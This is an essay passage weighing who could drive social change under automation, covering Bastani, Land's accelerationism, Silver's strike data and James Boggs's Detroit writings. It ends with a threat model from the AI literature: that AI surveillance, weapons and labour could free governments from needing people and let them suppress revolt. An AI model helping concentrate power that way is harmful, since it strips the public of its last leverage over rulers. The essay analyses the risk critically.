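Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, and later Aaron Bastani, have tried to answer that question from the left. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Williams call for full automation and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), Bastani wants machines to do all the work and society to own them. Firth and Preston (2025), in *Utopia in the Factory*, describe the phrase he took as his title as a joke among London activists. The "Fragment on Machines" is a central text for all three writers. Emile Ike, in *The Limits of Post-Operaist Marxism*, calls it the ultimate point of reference for left accelerationists such as Srnicek and Williams, who want to speed up technological change to get beyond capitalism.

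None of them expects ownership of the machines to change on its own. Firth and Preston describe Bastani's agent of change as a populist working-class movement that takes control of production once technology has advanced far enough. This is a weaker claim than saying that technology has replaced the working class as the agent of revolution. Machines would make drudgery unnecessary, and organised people would make sure that everyone benefited. Marx's remark that machinery can outlive its role as capital supports this position, since it implies that a new owner could use the same equipment differently.

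Firth and Preston argue, however, that employers developed much of this technology to control and exploit workers, and that it may continue to serve that purpose under different owners. This is probably truer of some machines than others. A welding robot might be as useful to a cooperative as to a corporation, but a wearable sensor that scores each worker's efficiency is designed to supervise. A cooperative could discard the sensors, but then it would be choosing among the tools of capitalism rather than simply taking them over.

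Advocates of full automation assume that people will find it easier to take control once machines do everything. Firth and Preston's other main objection, which is more damaging, is that these advocates do not make clear how people would do it. Levine and Wright's point about class capacities applies too, because workers who lose their jobs before they win control may no longer be able to win it. A movement could instead press for public ownership while employers still need workers, but then the political change would have to come before full automation.

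*Utopia in the Factory* also reports on research that the sociologists Firth and Preston did in 2019. They studied a British car plant with robots at nearly every stage of production, a workers' cooperative in Madison, Wisconsin, that builds custom automation equipment, and London Hackspace, a workshop whose members share tools and skills. They toured or observed the sites, studied documents and, by their own count, held 17 interviews, with a little over ten hours of material. The car company approved the findings before publication, and one of its managers conducted one of the interviews. Firth and Preston say they wanted to take workers' views seriously as a source of theory and were not aiming for scientific rigour.

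They were looking for tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. They were also looking for "hobbying", their term for playful making and experimenting that may hint at a different way of living. They conclude that both are critical to making things and cooperating, and that automated systems can never fully capture either. Ike finds a related belief in the Italian philosopher Paolo Virno, who held that some of workers' knowledge cannot pass into machinery.

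The interviews can show that people at these sites relied on such knowledge in 2019. They are poor evidence that machines will never acquire it, because a system can learn a skill from examples without anyone writing it down. They are also weak evidence about how a movement might take over an automated economy, since the questions were about people's work. Firth and Preston's criticism of Bastani's politics therefore depends on their reasoning, which I think is sound when they argue that he gives no route to power.

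### Land's runaway process

Nick Land sees no need for such a movement. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he describes modern history as a runaway process of positive feedback between commerce and industry. In positive feedback, a change leads to more change in the same direction. For example, larger markets make it profitable to build larger factories, which produce cheaper goods, which attract more buyers and enlarge the market again. The governor on a steam engine instead uses negative feedback, slowing the engine when it runs too fast and speeding it up when it runs too slowly, which keeps its speed roughly constant.

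His argument, with the rhetoric removed, goes roughly like this:

1. Commerce and industry stimulate each other, so their growth produces further growth.
2. As the loop tightens, it depends less and less on human purposes.
3. Political institutions need time to deliberate, and the process leaves them less and less of it.
4. Capitalism grows by continually destroying and replacing its own arrangements.
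5. So capital "revolutionizes itself" more thoroughly than any outside revolution could.

Land draws support from an 1848 speech in which Marx said he favoured free trade because it hastened the social revolution. Marx thought free trade would push the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme. Land keeps the idea of acceleration but gives workers no particular role in it. He calls mankind the "temporary host" of the process.

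This argument has some merit. If competition forces firms to innovate, as Brenner argued, automation can spread even if no owner wants an automated society. In the 1990s, Land expected artificial intelligence to overtake biological intelligence within a few decades, according to *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a critical study of his philosophy by Linartas Tuomas (2022). That prediction sounds much less far-fetched now than it did then. Tuomas thinks Land follows real and important tendencies of capitalism, but with too little critical distance.

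The feedback premise is weaker than it looks, however, because positive feedback runs away only if each round produces at least as much change as the one before. If an initial growth of 10 leads to a further 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total approaches 20. If each round is 10 per cent larger than the last, growth continues until something runs out. Land has to show that commerce and industry behave in the second way and will continue to do so. Tuomas raises the climate crisis against him, which is the kind of limit that growth can bring on itself.

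Slow institutions can also govern fast processes by setting rules in advance. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too far, so nobody has to make that decision during the crash. Land could reply that such devices only delay the process, but then he would need evidence that the delays keep getting shorter. The speed of trading by itself doesn't show that.

Alex Williams disputed the conclusion on different grounds. In their 2013 manifesto, he and Srnicek separated technological acceleration from capitalism. They accused Land of confusing acceleration with speed, arguing that capitalism can move very fast while its basic rules stay the same. If Williams is right, premise 4 describes constant change within capitalism and does not support the idea that capitalism overthrows itself.

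Land replies that the separation is artificial, because anything that can consistently feed social acceleration must by its nature be capital. But if a government took over every factory, abolished private shareholding and automated faster than private firms ever had, the state factories would still be capital by Land's definition, and their success would confirm his theory. No change in ownership could then count against the claim that capital is the real revolutionary. Land also points out that left accelerationism soon turned back into traditional socialist politics, but the failure of a political movement doesn't show that its distinction was false.

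Benjamin Noys, the critic who named accelerationism, objected to its mood as much as its logic. Oscar Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself* (2026), reports Noys's warning that accelerationists risk making capitalism's destructive speed a source of theoretical excitement. According to Firth and Preston, Noys also thinks accelerationism returns under particular conditions of capitalism and reflects deeper alienation in times of crisis. This may explain the appeal of Land's account, but it doesn't show that the account is wrong.

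Tyler also argues that Land's description of capitalism as an inhuman intelligence obscures labour, colonial violence, law and class conflict. These may be among the causes of what Land wants to explain. If an employer automates after a strike, or because a new law makes dismissals cheaper, the feedback loop alone doesn't explain why automation happened there and then.

### Can a process without purposes make a revolution?

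Capital in Land's account is an agent in the sense that it causes change, as frost does, but he seems to claim more for it than that. Tuomas interprets Land's capital as an independent agent with its own aims, while Land writes that the process has no purpose beyond its own growth. Tyler explains the middle position using "teleonomy", Land's term for systems that behave as if they had goals, although nothing in them need intend anything.

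Markets can work in a similar way to natural selection. If firms that save labour survive and the others close, the economy will come to look as though it were trying to get rid of workers. This requires nothing mysterious, and it gives Land a better argument than his talk of hosts and masters.

But markets select firms under rules that people make and enforce. Courts uphold contracts, police protect factories, and bankruptcy law determines what happens to a firm that can't pay its debts. If a government gave every displaced worker a share in the machines, or protected firms that kept their staff, different firms would survive. Calling capital the agent therefore leaves out people who could change its direction, even if they seldom do. Land can say that they have become too slow to matter, but that is a claim about how institutions perform, and it may hold only in some countries.

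A process without purposes could still help cause a revolution, as the steam engine did in Engels's account. Land's conclusion depends more on whether the process he describes changes ownership at all.

In Steedman's example, the workers' share of the consumer good falls from half to nothing. This is a basic change in who works, and it also changes the relations of production, because the owners no longer need workers. But the same people still own everything, including the machines, and their income has doubled. Most people who have called for a revolution would have considered this a defeat.

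Land's best reply is that ownership no longer means much once owners must do whatever competition requires. If every owner has to automate or go out of business, shareholders no longer control the firms they legally own, so who rules has changed after all. This is partly true of a small firm with powerful rivals. It is harder to believe of the owners in a fully automated economy. They can consume what the machines produce, sell the machines or turn them off, and the people who used to work there can do none of these things.

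## The case that workers remain the agents of change

As long as a factory has any workers, they can at least stop work, which its owners have reason to fear. In his writings of the early 1840s, Marx singled out the proletariat largely because of how much it suffered. By the time he wrote *Capital*, its position in production mattered to him at least as much.

### Why Marx and Engels chose wage workers

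Factories bring workers together, where they can see that a wage cut affects all of them. Peasants on separate plots may share a grievance and never act on it jointly. In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels argued that industry unites labourers who had been isolated by competition, and that railways put workers in different towns in touch with one another. They admitted that competition among workers kept breaking up this organisation, but expected it to re-form stronger each time.

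Employers also need workers to run production and to make a profit. Marx argued in *Capital* that capitalists install machinery to make goods cheaper, not to lighten anyone's work. Cheaper goods shorten the part of the day in which workers cover their own wages. If cheaper food and clothing reduce that part from four hours to three, an employer with an eight-hour day gets five hours of unpaid work instead of four. On this view, capitalists want more unpaid work from each worker, but as a class they can never do without workers altogether.

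Wage workers have no productive property to defend. A ruined weaver could hope to get his own loom back, but a steelworks can't be divided into separate workshops, so steelworkers who want to own it have to own it together.

Marx and Engels also held that the workers' interests were the general interest. They argued that earlier classes that won power had used it to protect their own way of taking wealth from others, but that workers had no such system to protect. The *Manifesto* calls the workers' movement one of "the immense majority, in the interest of the immense majority". This is the most doubtful of the reasons, because a male wage worker in 1848 might have gained from his wife's unpaid work or from cheap goods made in the colonies, and so could have had something to lose from equality.

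### What automation does to these reasons

Marx knew that machines could undermine the workers' position. In the chapter of *Capital* on machinery, he wrote that once a machine handles the tool, the worker's labour power loses its exchange value, and the worker becomes unsaleable, like paper money withdrawn by law. Marx also wrote that factories repel and attract workers by turns, shedding them when new machines arrive and hiring again when trade expands. The working class would therefore keep growing, as he expected, only if industry expanded faster than machines replaced people.

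Automation most weakens the claims that factories gather workers and that employers need them. It leaves few workers in the places where they used to meet, though those few may still be able to stop production. Fear of being replaced can also discourage them, as James Boggs thought it had in Detroit.

The claim that profit needs workers can mean that only human labour creates surplus value, and Steedman's example counts against that. It can also mean that production stops when workers stop working, which is all a strike requires. This is true wherever machines still need people to load, supply or repair them, whatever the source of profit.

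Automation doesn't give workers any property, and someone who has lost a job to a machine has even less to defend. As long as most people live by wages, the interests of wage earners also remain those of a majority. Workers therefore still have most of their motives for change after automation. Levine and Wright's criticism of Cohen implies that whether workers remain agents of change depends mainly on what happens to their power.

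### Where workers' power comes from

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright returned to this subject in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), twenty years after his critique of Cohen. He introduced the distinction between associational power, which comes from organising, and structural power, which comes from workers' place in the economy.

Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divides workers' structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when they have scarce skills, when unemployment is low, or when they can live without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power when production is so tightly integrated that a stoppage at one point halts much of the rest. The only technician who understands a production line's control software has both kinds, while a cleaner who is easily replaced may have neither.

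New technology can reduce one kind of worker power while increasing another. The assembly line made craft skills less valuable, so car companies could hire people with no industrial experience. But it also allowed a few people to stop an entire plant. In December 1936, workers sat down inside two General Motors body plants in Flint, Michigan. Unemployment was high and their union was weak, so they had little marketplace or associational power. But General Motors' plants depended on one another, and its output fell from 50,000 cars in December to 125 in the first week of February. By 12 March, the company had signed a contract with the United Auto Workers.

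The French philosopher André Gorz, whose *Farewell to the Working Class* Simon Pirani discusses in a 2021 book review, thought that workers could still stop production but could no longer run it. They could refuse bad conditions, but automation and the growing complexity of production meant that they no longer understood or controlled the whole process. He therefore saw no point in taking over the factory as it stood. Skilled metalworkers had once known enough about production to make workers' control plausible, but engineers and managers later took over much of that knowledge.

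Workers' power can also lead to a bargain instead of a revolution. Erik Olin Wright argued that as workers organise, employers lose at first because they can no longer make decisions alone. Beyond a certain point, he argued, further organisation benefits employers too. Strong unions can help organise training, for example, and workers whose jobs are secure are more willing to accept new technology. Wright offered this as a theoretical model and did not test it systematically. If he was right, though, a working class strong enough to threaten capitalism might do better to compromise with employers.

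### Unrest follows investment

Silver's main argument is that employers can weaken workers in one place but keep creating strong workforces elsewhere. To trace this, she and her colleagues in the World Labor Group read the indexes of *The Times* of London and the *New York Times* for 1870 to 1996 and recorded every report of labour unrest they found, including strikes, demonstrations, factory occupations and food riots. They left out each newspaper's reports on its own country, which would have swamped the rest. They found 91,947 mentions of unrest in 168 countries. Silver discusses the project in *The Time-Space Mapping of World Labor Unrest*.

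Newspapers report only a fraction of labour unrest, so the database cannot show how many strikes took place. The group used it to identify periods when unrest in a country was unusually high. Newspapers tend to ignore routine strikes and report exceptional ones, which suits that purpose. The group also checked its results against labour histories and the available strike statistics.

In the car industry, the centre of unrest moved from one region to another. North America accounted for 75 per cent of mentions of unrest in the 1930s and 1940s but only 15 per cent in the 1970s. North-western Europe's share rose from 23 per cent to almost half in the 1960s and 1970s, and southern Europe's reached 32 per cent in the 1970s. The share of rapidly industrialising countries such as Brazil, South Africa and South Korea rose from 3 per cent in the 1970s to 40 per cent in the 1990s.

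Because these are shares, they don't show whether total unrest fell. If unrest fell by half in Brazil and by three-quarters everywhere else, Brazil's share would rise. Particular strikes are better evidence that new workforces became powerful. São Bernardo, the centre of Brazil's car industry, had 4,030 manufacturing workers in 1950 and 75,118 in 1970. In May 1978, workers at its Saab-Scania plant reported for their shift and refused to start their machines. The stoppage spread within days to Mercedes, Ford, Volkswagen and Chrysler, and the strikers won large wage rises and recognition for independent unions. In August 1987, more than 20,000 South Korean workers occupied Hyundai buildings, and the company, which had long opposed unions, recognised one within days.

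Silver calls the relocation of production a "spatial fix" for employers' problems with profits and control. Employers can also try a "technological fix", by automating or reorganising work, or a "product fix", by moving into newer industries. In her account, none of these has solved their problems permanently. The main labour conflicts moved from textiles in the nineteenth century to cars in the twentieth.

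The workers' gains often didn't last either. Companies brought each new wave of unrest in the car industry under control faster than the last. After the strikes of 1969, Fiat's workers won a say in work speeds and the introduction of new machinery. By 1980 the company could bypass their councils, and it cut its workforce from 140,000 to 90,000 through automation and rationalisation.

The strikes also helped bring about major political changes, but they left the car plants in private hands. Brazil's unions helped win a constitutional right to strike, and South Africa's took a leading part in the struggle against apartheid.

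Unrest followed investment because carmakers that expanded in Brazil and South Korea had to hire very large numbers of people, many of them migrants from other regions, and these new workforces went on strike. A company that builds a dark factory abroad moves its capital without creating a comparable workforce. Silver's finding supports the case that workers remain the agents of change only if employers continue to hire on a large scale somewhere, in the same industry or a new one. Her data end in 1996, so they can't show whether employers will.

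### How new kinds of worker emerge

The Italian workerists, Marxist intellectuals and activists of the 1960s, tried to explain how one working class gives way to another. They used the term "class composition" for how production shapes workers and their struggles, and how those struggles shape production.

*Disrupting Disruption* (Upadhya, 2018) describes the process as a cycle. Workers win enough to reduce profits, and employers respond by investing in machinery and reorganising production. This breaks up the workforce whose strength depended on the old methods, a step workerists call decomposition. But the new methods create new kinds of work, and the people who do this work find their own ways to organise, which is recomposition. The car assembly line, for example, undermined the unions of skilled craftsmen, but then brought together the less skilled workers who built mass unions and,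 in some countries, mass communist parties.

The second half of the cycle, recomposition, is less certain than the first. Employers have an obvious reason to break up a workforce that threatens their profits, but no reason to create another with the same power. If they have a choice, past strikes give them a reason to prefer technology that needs fewer workers in strategic positions. Recomposition may have followed earlier reorganisations because employers had no good way to avoid hiring.

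Upadhya instead criticises the theory for neglecting the people who develop the technology. Programmers and engineers are workers too, and if they organised, they might influence the design of machines before employers installed them. This would extend the theory to automated industries, but only if well-paid designers sided with the people whose jobs their products eliminate.

The American writer Mike Davis made a more modest case for the old working class, which he thought had been "demoted in agency, not fired from history". Machinists, nurses, lorry drivers and teachers still formed the organised base defending labour's past gains in Western Europe, North America and Japan. But their unions were no longer growing, and the people joining the world's labour force increasingly lacked jobs or wages. Davis thought socialism had little future unless large numbers of informal workers also found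 a source of collective strength, and he left open whether they would.

I think this is the most defensible version of the view, because it does not require a powerful new industrial workforce to appear whenever an old one declines. It is also a weaker claim, since organised workers might be necessary to a revolution without being numerous or strong enough to make one by themselves.

### Whether the theory could be wrong

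Pirani quotes the historian Steve Wright, who described the workerists' problem as whether the reorganisation of production had destroyed the proletariat, or whether the proletariat was like "some single-celled creature" that could keep dividing without losing its genetic code. If every displaced group becomes a new part of the working class, no amount of automation could show that the class had lost its role.

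The working class can be defined broadly enough to support the case that workers remain the agents of change. Silver includes everyone who must sell their labour power to survive, whether they work for a company, work for the state or have no job. The Greek Marxist Nicos Poulantzas used a far narrower definition that excluded clerical, bank and public-sector workers. Choonara's *A class act* cites Erik Olin Wright's estimate that this definition would have put 70 per cent of the American labour force of 1969 in the petty bourgeoisie. Under Wright's own early definition, 41 to 54 per cent were workers, and the potential base for a socialist movement was 60 to 70 per cent. The choice of definition can therefore more than double the size of the class.

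Defenders can reply that a definition determines only who belongs to a class, not what the class can do. An unemployed welder still has to sell his labour power, so it is reasonable to call him a worker, but that does not mean he can still stop a shipyard. The theory becomes unfalsifiable only if its defenders treat the number of people who depend on wages as evidence of how much power workers have.

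Silver's version can be tested against evidence. She found that strong labour movements emerged wherever mass production of cars expanded rapidly, except in Japan. She attributes this exception to an earlier wave of unrest, just after the Second World War, which led carmakers to guarantee jobs to a core workforce and buy parts from layers of cheaper subcontractors. This may well be right, but her theory is harder to refute if she can cite unrest from before an expansion as well as after it.

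She also predicted in 2003 that strong, independent car workers' movements would probably emerge in Mexico and China within a decade. China did see the unrest she expected. In 2010 a strike at a Honda parts plant in Foshan stopped the company's car assembly across the country. But the movement she predicted did not emerge there, and China still has no independent unions.

Silver warns against declaring labour movements dead too early. Observers in the early twentieth century thought mass production would destroy them, because it made craft skills obsolete and brought together workers of many nationalities. People decided that the assembly line had strengthened workers only after mass unions had succeeded. The warning is fair, but someone could repeat it in any decade of decline. To count as a prediction, it needs a time limit or a description of the workers who are supposed to become powerful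 next.

### Whether shared conditions produce shared aims

Marx expected industry to make workers more alike, and so to unite them across nations. Silver thinks Marx confused the employer's point of view with the worker's. Employers may treat workers as interchangeable, but this gives workers a reason to insist on their differences. If a firm can replace skilled men with cheaper women or immigrants, the men can protect themselves by keeping the others out. Craft unions did this by restricting apprenticeships, and in the 1920s the American labour movement helped to close the country to mass immigration.

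Her database even counts action by one group of workers against competition from another as labour unrest, which fits her purpose of recording resistance to being treated as a commodity. A rise in recorded unrest therefore does not necessarily mean that solidarity among workers has grown.

Workers have also fought to remove such barriers. After the Second World War, trade unionists in British and French colonies in Africa used the colonial powers' own language of universal rights to demand equal treatment for all workers in the empire, black and white. Britain and France responded partly by moving the colonies towards independence, which limited their obligations to African workers.

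Defenders of working-class agency usually answer that shared conditions give people a common problem and a chance to tackle it together, but that the common aim has to come from organising. The historian E. P. Thompson thought that people discover themselves as a class in the course of struggle. Silver takes no position on whether militancy creates class consciousness or depends on it. Erik Olin Wright assumes in his model that everyone in the same class position has the same interests, but he admits that this simplification causes problems when applied to real societies.

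This answer is more plausible than the claim that factories automatically produce a revolutionary class, but it relies on unions and parties for much of what Marx expected industry to do. They would have to unite people whom automation affects very differently, such as technicians with newly scarce skills and assemblers whose skills have become worthless. Silver thinks it plausible that workers who face intense competition will try to exclude others, while newly formed working classes will challenge their own exclusion. If automation mostly threatens established workers and creates few new workforces, her reasoning suggests that it will lead to more attempts to protect particular jobs and less joint action against owners.

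## The case that agency passes to the people automation displaces

If employers stop creating large new workforces, the people they no longer need may have the best reason to want a different society. James Boggs made this case in *The American Revolution*, a short book published in 1963 and included in full in his *Pages from a Black Radical's Notebook* (2011). Boggs worked on the motor line at Chrysler's Jefferson plant in Detroit for more than twenty years and was active in the United Auto Workers (UAW). He argued that automation was ending the industrial worker's leading role, and that the next revolt would come from people outside the plants.

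### What Boggs saw at Chrysler

Boggs wrote that management began introducing automation rapidly after 1955. At a new plant in Trenton, Michigan, 596 people did the machine-shop work that had taken 1,800 at the old Jefferson plant. This two-thirds reduction understates the labour saved, because Trenton also machined parts for Chrysler's other plants. If Trenton made twice as many parts as Jefferson had, the labour per part fell by about five-sixths.

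Machines did not account for all of this. The company also made people tend more of the old machines, a practice Boggs called "man-o-mation". He thought car workers now did in eight hours what had once taken them twelve. At that pace, 1,200 people could have done the work of 1,800 without any new equipment. The word "automation" comes from a department that Ford set up in 1947. According to RealClearBooks' *The Automation Myth* (2022), the department's proposals relied mainly on nineteenth-century technology for speeding up the line. In *Labor's End* (2022), the historian Jason Resnikoff argues that talk of automation hid harder work and labour's loss of power. Boggs's figures show that Chrysler needed far fewer people, but they don't show how much of the change was due to electronic controls.

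Workers resisted with wildcat strikes, held without the union's permission. Boggs reported 700 in three years at Chrysler, or more than four a week. The UAW had conceded in 1948 that management could run production as it saw fit, and its officials sent the strikers back to work each time. Eventually the union agreed to let the company dismiss anyone who joined a second wildcat after a warning. In 1958 it kept its members at work for four months without a contract while the company introduced new work standards. Boggs was a fierce critic of the union's leaders and gave no source for his strike figures, but he had seen the union give ground while he worked on the shop floor.

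He also described how the union separated its employed members from its unemployed ones. In December 1958, laid-off workers began picketing the plants and the union to protest overtime. The union helped obtain a ruling that such picketing of plants violated the contract. At its next convention, the union decided that unemployed members would keep their votes only if they reported to their local branch in the last ten days of every month.

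Boggs attributed the decline in strikes partly to fear of replacement, but he also blamed the workers themselves. Many took overtime while others had no job, and he thought they would rather give up a principle than risk losing their cars, refrigerators and televisions in a strike.

### From unemployment to the "outsiders"

Farmers who lost their work to machines in the 1920s could move to the cities and join the assembly lines. Boggs thought displaced factory workers had no similar place to go, because industry could already make everything consumers wanted, and automation was reaching offices too. Retraining would not help if new machines made the new skills obsolete before people finished learning them.

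Boggs placed most of his hopes in people who had never had a steady job. Older workers had pensions and seniority to protect, but these "outsiders" had no claim on any company and so no stake in the existing system. They could also see that the country was rich enough to support them even if they did not work. They had no employer to fight, so Boggs expected them to fight the government, which he said was already paying for most automation through research and defence spending. He admitted that he did not know how they would do it.

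Boggs wanted to separate the right to live from the duty to work. To begin, companies would install the best machines and release their longest-serving workers first, on full pay. Outsiders would receive a weekly cheque, though he thought money alone would leave them idle and empty. He also expected people still at work to resent paying taxes to support those without jobs, and a counter-revolutionary movement to grow out of that resentment.

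Boggs thought Black Americans would lead the revolt. Employers had hired them last, into the jobs that automation was now eliminating. But he did not think economic grievances were enough to cause a revolution in so rich a country. He argued that each wave of immigrants had eventually found a place in American society, while Black people remained excluded. To win equality, they would have to change the courts, schools, workplaces and government together. They had also been on the offensive since the mid-1950s, with boycotts, sit-ins and, in Monroe, North Carolina, armed self-defence.

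This part of the argument depends less on automation than it appears to. Boggs estimated that about 4 million of the country's 12 million production workers were Black. These workers were not outsiders in his sense, and they could still strike. If racial exclusion made people revolutionary, automation added to their grievances but did not give them their revolutionary role. Boggs also wrote that no revolution could succeed unless working people, the bulk of the population, joined in. In his account, then, the outsiders take the initiative from industrial workers but cannot finish the revolution without them.

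### The break with C. L. R. James

Boggs developed these ideas in Correspondence, a small Marxist group named after its newspaper. The Trinidadian theorist C. L. R. James had founded the group in 1941, and after he had to leave the United States in 1953, he tried to lead it by letter. *An Ending and a Beginning* (2011) traces the two men's disagreements to 1956–57. In autumn 1961 Boggs, by then the group's chairman, began a document of more than eighty pages that later became *The American Revolution*. In it he argued that the group had to go beyond Marxism, and that the Black struggle might play the role Marxists had reserved for the working class.

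James at first encouraged Boggs. In a letter of 2 November 1961, which he later published in *The Destruction of a Workers Paper* (James, 1962), he told Boggs that the group had long needed a serious analysis of American development and that the paper could print it. In December, however, the editorial board asked James to put his views to the organisation, rather than in articles for the paper, while the group was deciding its direction. On 15 January 1962, James broke off "all relations, political and personal" with everyone who supported the resolution. He said he would always oppose people who called themselves Marxists but thought it open to discussion whether the working class would build socialism.

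The participants disagreed about who had behaved badly. The philosopher Grace Lee Boggs (1993) wrote in *Thinking and Acting Dialectically* that her husband had only wanted the group to discuss James's articles alongside its other documents. Martin Glaberman (1962), who sided with James, wrote in *An Introductory Statement* that a majority had voted to print the articles, and that the Boggses then left and used a legal technicality to keep the newspaper.

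James's supporters did not dismiss the Black struggle. In a letter printed in *Working Class Journalism* (1962), a member who signed himself Frank argued that the struggle was valid in its own right but that the paper had failed to connect it with the working class. He cited recent strikes over thousands of local grievances as evidence that car workers were still willing to fight. Glaberman thought the Boggses had mistaken the union's failings for the workers'. In another letter, which James endorsed, he wrote that workers lacked power, not rights.

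The evidence from Chrysler partly supports each side. Seven hundred wildcat strikes are hard to reconcile with a passive workforce, but the workers who took overtime while others were unemployed were not acting as a united class. Grace Lee Boggs added that white workers had been passive or openly hostile towards the Black movement, although the group had expected the movement to rouse them. James could have disputed this evidence, but he ruled the question out of discussion and so had no way of finding out whether he was wrong.

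### A memorandum, the outcasts and the "non-class"

Boggs also belonged to the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, which sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. The three revolutions were in weaponry, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machines. The committee argued that cybernation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and that the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. The argument was close to Boggs's forecast, and the guaranteed income was close to his weekly cheque. But the committee asked the government to manage the change, while Boggs, in *The American Revolution*, expected the outsiders to fight the government for it.

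The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse came closer to Boggs on who might revolt. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that rising consumption had reconciled most workers to the existing order. Beneath them were the outcasts and outsiders, including persecuted racial minorities, the unemployed and the unemployable. He thought their opposition was revolutionary even if their ideas were not, but he saw only a chance that anything would come of it. Boggs was taking part in a movement that was already winning victories, and he thought its members would have to work out a political programme and take power.

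André Gorz defined the group much more broadly in *Farewell to the Working Class* (1980). His "non-class of non-workers" included the unemployed, temporary and part-time workers, and people whose jobs meant nothing to them. He thought they wanted more of life to be free from work, but he gave them no historic mission and did not expect them to take over the state. Unlike Boggs's outsiders, many of them had jobs and could in principle strike, but they had less in common with one another.

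### What became of the forecasts

Boggs wrote in 1963 that the United States was "headed toward full unemployment, not full employment", but official unemployment fell from 5.7 per cent that year to 3.5 per cent in 1969. Leo Huberman and Paul Sweezy, the socialist editors who published the book, partly disagreed with him in their foreword, arguing that corporations searching for profit would keep creating jobs in sales, entertainment and personal services. They expected this to slow the rise in unemployment but not stop it, so they were also too pessimistic about the rest of the decade.

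Service jobs later absorbed most of the people who Boggs thought had nowhere to go, as The Brooklyn Rail points out, and in the 1970s they also took in tens of millions of women. The Vietnam War did expand arms production and the army in the late 1960s, and Boggs might have answered that war spending was sustaining employment. But service jobs kept multiplying after the war ended. He also overestimated what machines could do, writing that an engineer could already speak his ideas into a tape recorder and have a computer turn them into a design, which was far beyond ordinary engineering offices in 1963.

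He was closer to the truth about Detroit, where factory jobs disappeared while national employment grew. Thirty years later, Grace Lee Boggs reported that people there were asking what would happen to young people who could no longer get work in the plants.

Displaced workers can find new jobs and still belong to the surplus population. *An Identical Abject Subject*, an essay in the communist journal *Endnotes*, argues that industries shed labour when productivity rises faster than output. Most people can't afford to stay unemployed, so they take badly paid service jobs, many of which exist only because the pay is so low, or scrape a living from informal self-employment.

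This explains how Boggs could have been right about displacement and wrong about unemployment. But it also makes his outsiders harder to identify, because a low-paid cleaner who still depends on a wage and has to keep an employer satisfied is not outside the system in the way he described.

Endnotes rejects the idea that the surplus population is a new revolutionary agent, and argues that no part of the working class inherits the role factory workers once had. Workers with secure jobs may fear that letting others in will weaken their bargaining position, while insecure workers may suspect that they are being asked to fight for other people's interests. The journal sees revolutionary potential only when such groups struggle together despite their mutual suspicion.

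A companion essay, *Afterword* (2017), explains why that role had seemed secure. Socialists expected industry to gather workers into a majority and later, as productivity rose, to expel them from the factories. The expulsion began only in the 1970s, and it ruined the labour movement. Boggs was therefore unfair to say that Marxists had never considered a capitalism that did not need a mass of workers. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German socialism, wrote in 1892 that machines would be to modern people what slaves had been to the Athenians, though he expected the workers to have won by then.

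### Whether people outside production have power

The main objection to Boggs follows from Levine and Wright's criticism of Cohen, which is that displaced people have the strongest grievance but the least power to act on it. The 596 workers at Trenton could have halted the Chrysler plants that relied on their parts, but the 1,200 or so people whose jobs had gone could not stop production by staying at home. Boggs saw that technicians were gaining "strategic power in production", but he doubted that they would use it because they enjoyed their work, earned good salaries and had never had to struggle for anything.

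Employers may even benefit from having displaced people nearby. *When Exclusion Replaces Exploitation* recalls that Alan Budd, a former economic adviser to Margaret Thatcher, wondered in 1992 whether her government's fight against inflation had been a cover for weakening workers by raising unemployment. This was only a suspicion, though an insider's, and higher unemployment can weaken workers even if nobody intends it to.

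Boggs's side could reply that people can disrupt more than production. According to Patrick King's *Introduction to Boggs* (2017), the Organization for Black Power, which the Boggses helped to form in 1965, proposed organising the city as workers had organised the factories in the 1930s. The Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, had already shown in 1955–56 that passengers could put pressure on a bus company. Displaced workers can also occupy public offices, vote out a government or block the roads that supply a factory. If an assembly line has only a few hours' worth of parts, a blocked road can stop it as effectively as a strike.

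But a blockade is harder to keep up than a strike. Strikers only have to stay away, and the police can't easily force skilled people to do careful work. People who block a road have to keep returning to it, and the police may clear it in an afternoon. Governments can also use benefits to prevent unrest. Boggs expected Washington to extend unemployment benefits whenever it feared that the unemployed were becoming desperate. This implies that the unemployed have some leverage, though winning a larger benefit is a long way from changing who owns the machines.

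Taking over city government has a similar limit. A city can run its police and schools, but it can't stop a car company from moving away and taking its jobs and taxes with it. King also describes how, in the years after Black Power, Black officials gained office while the grassroots movements behind them lost strength.

Some of the young radicals who discussed politics at the Boggses' home went back to the factories and became the core of the League of Revolutionary Black Workers, formed in 1969 to unite militant groups in Detroit's car plants. One of its leaders, John Watson, wanted to build towards a national general strike, and the League tried to connect conflicts in the plants with those in the surrounding neighbourhoods. Boggs welcomed the League, though it relied on workplace power that he had expected to vanish. Such an alliance could give displaced people some influence over production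 if those still at work were willing to strike on their behalf. The UAW had made such strikes less likely a decade earlier by requiring laid-off members to report every month or lose their votes.

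## The case that full automation leaves most people without leverage

Displaced workers in Detroit could ask the people still working in the plants to strike for them. If machines did every job, including those of soldiers and police officers, there would be no one left to ask. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take seriously the possibility that automation will go that far. They argue that most people would then lose their leverage over owners and governments, and with it the ability to carry out a revolution.

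### Why rulers need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states made many political concessions because they depended on their people to run the economy, pay taxes and fight. Governments had reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed willing soldiers. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that people overlook it because no society has been without it. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it.

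AI could end the need for people in all three roles. If AI does most of the work, much of the tax revenue will come from AI profits. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace many police officers and soldiers. A government would then lose little by ignoring the public, and might break up protests before they put any pressure on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe revolution as a last resort that people have always had, and think such a state could take it away.

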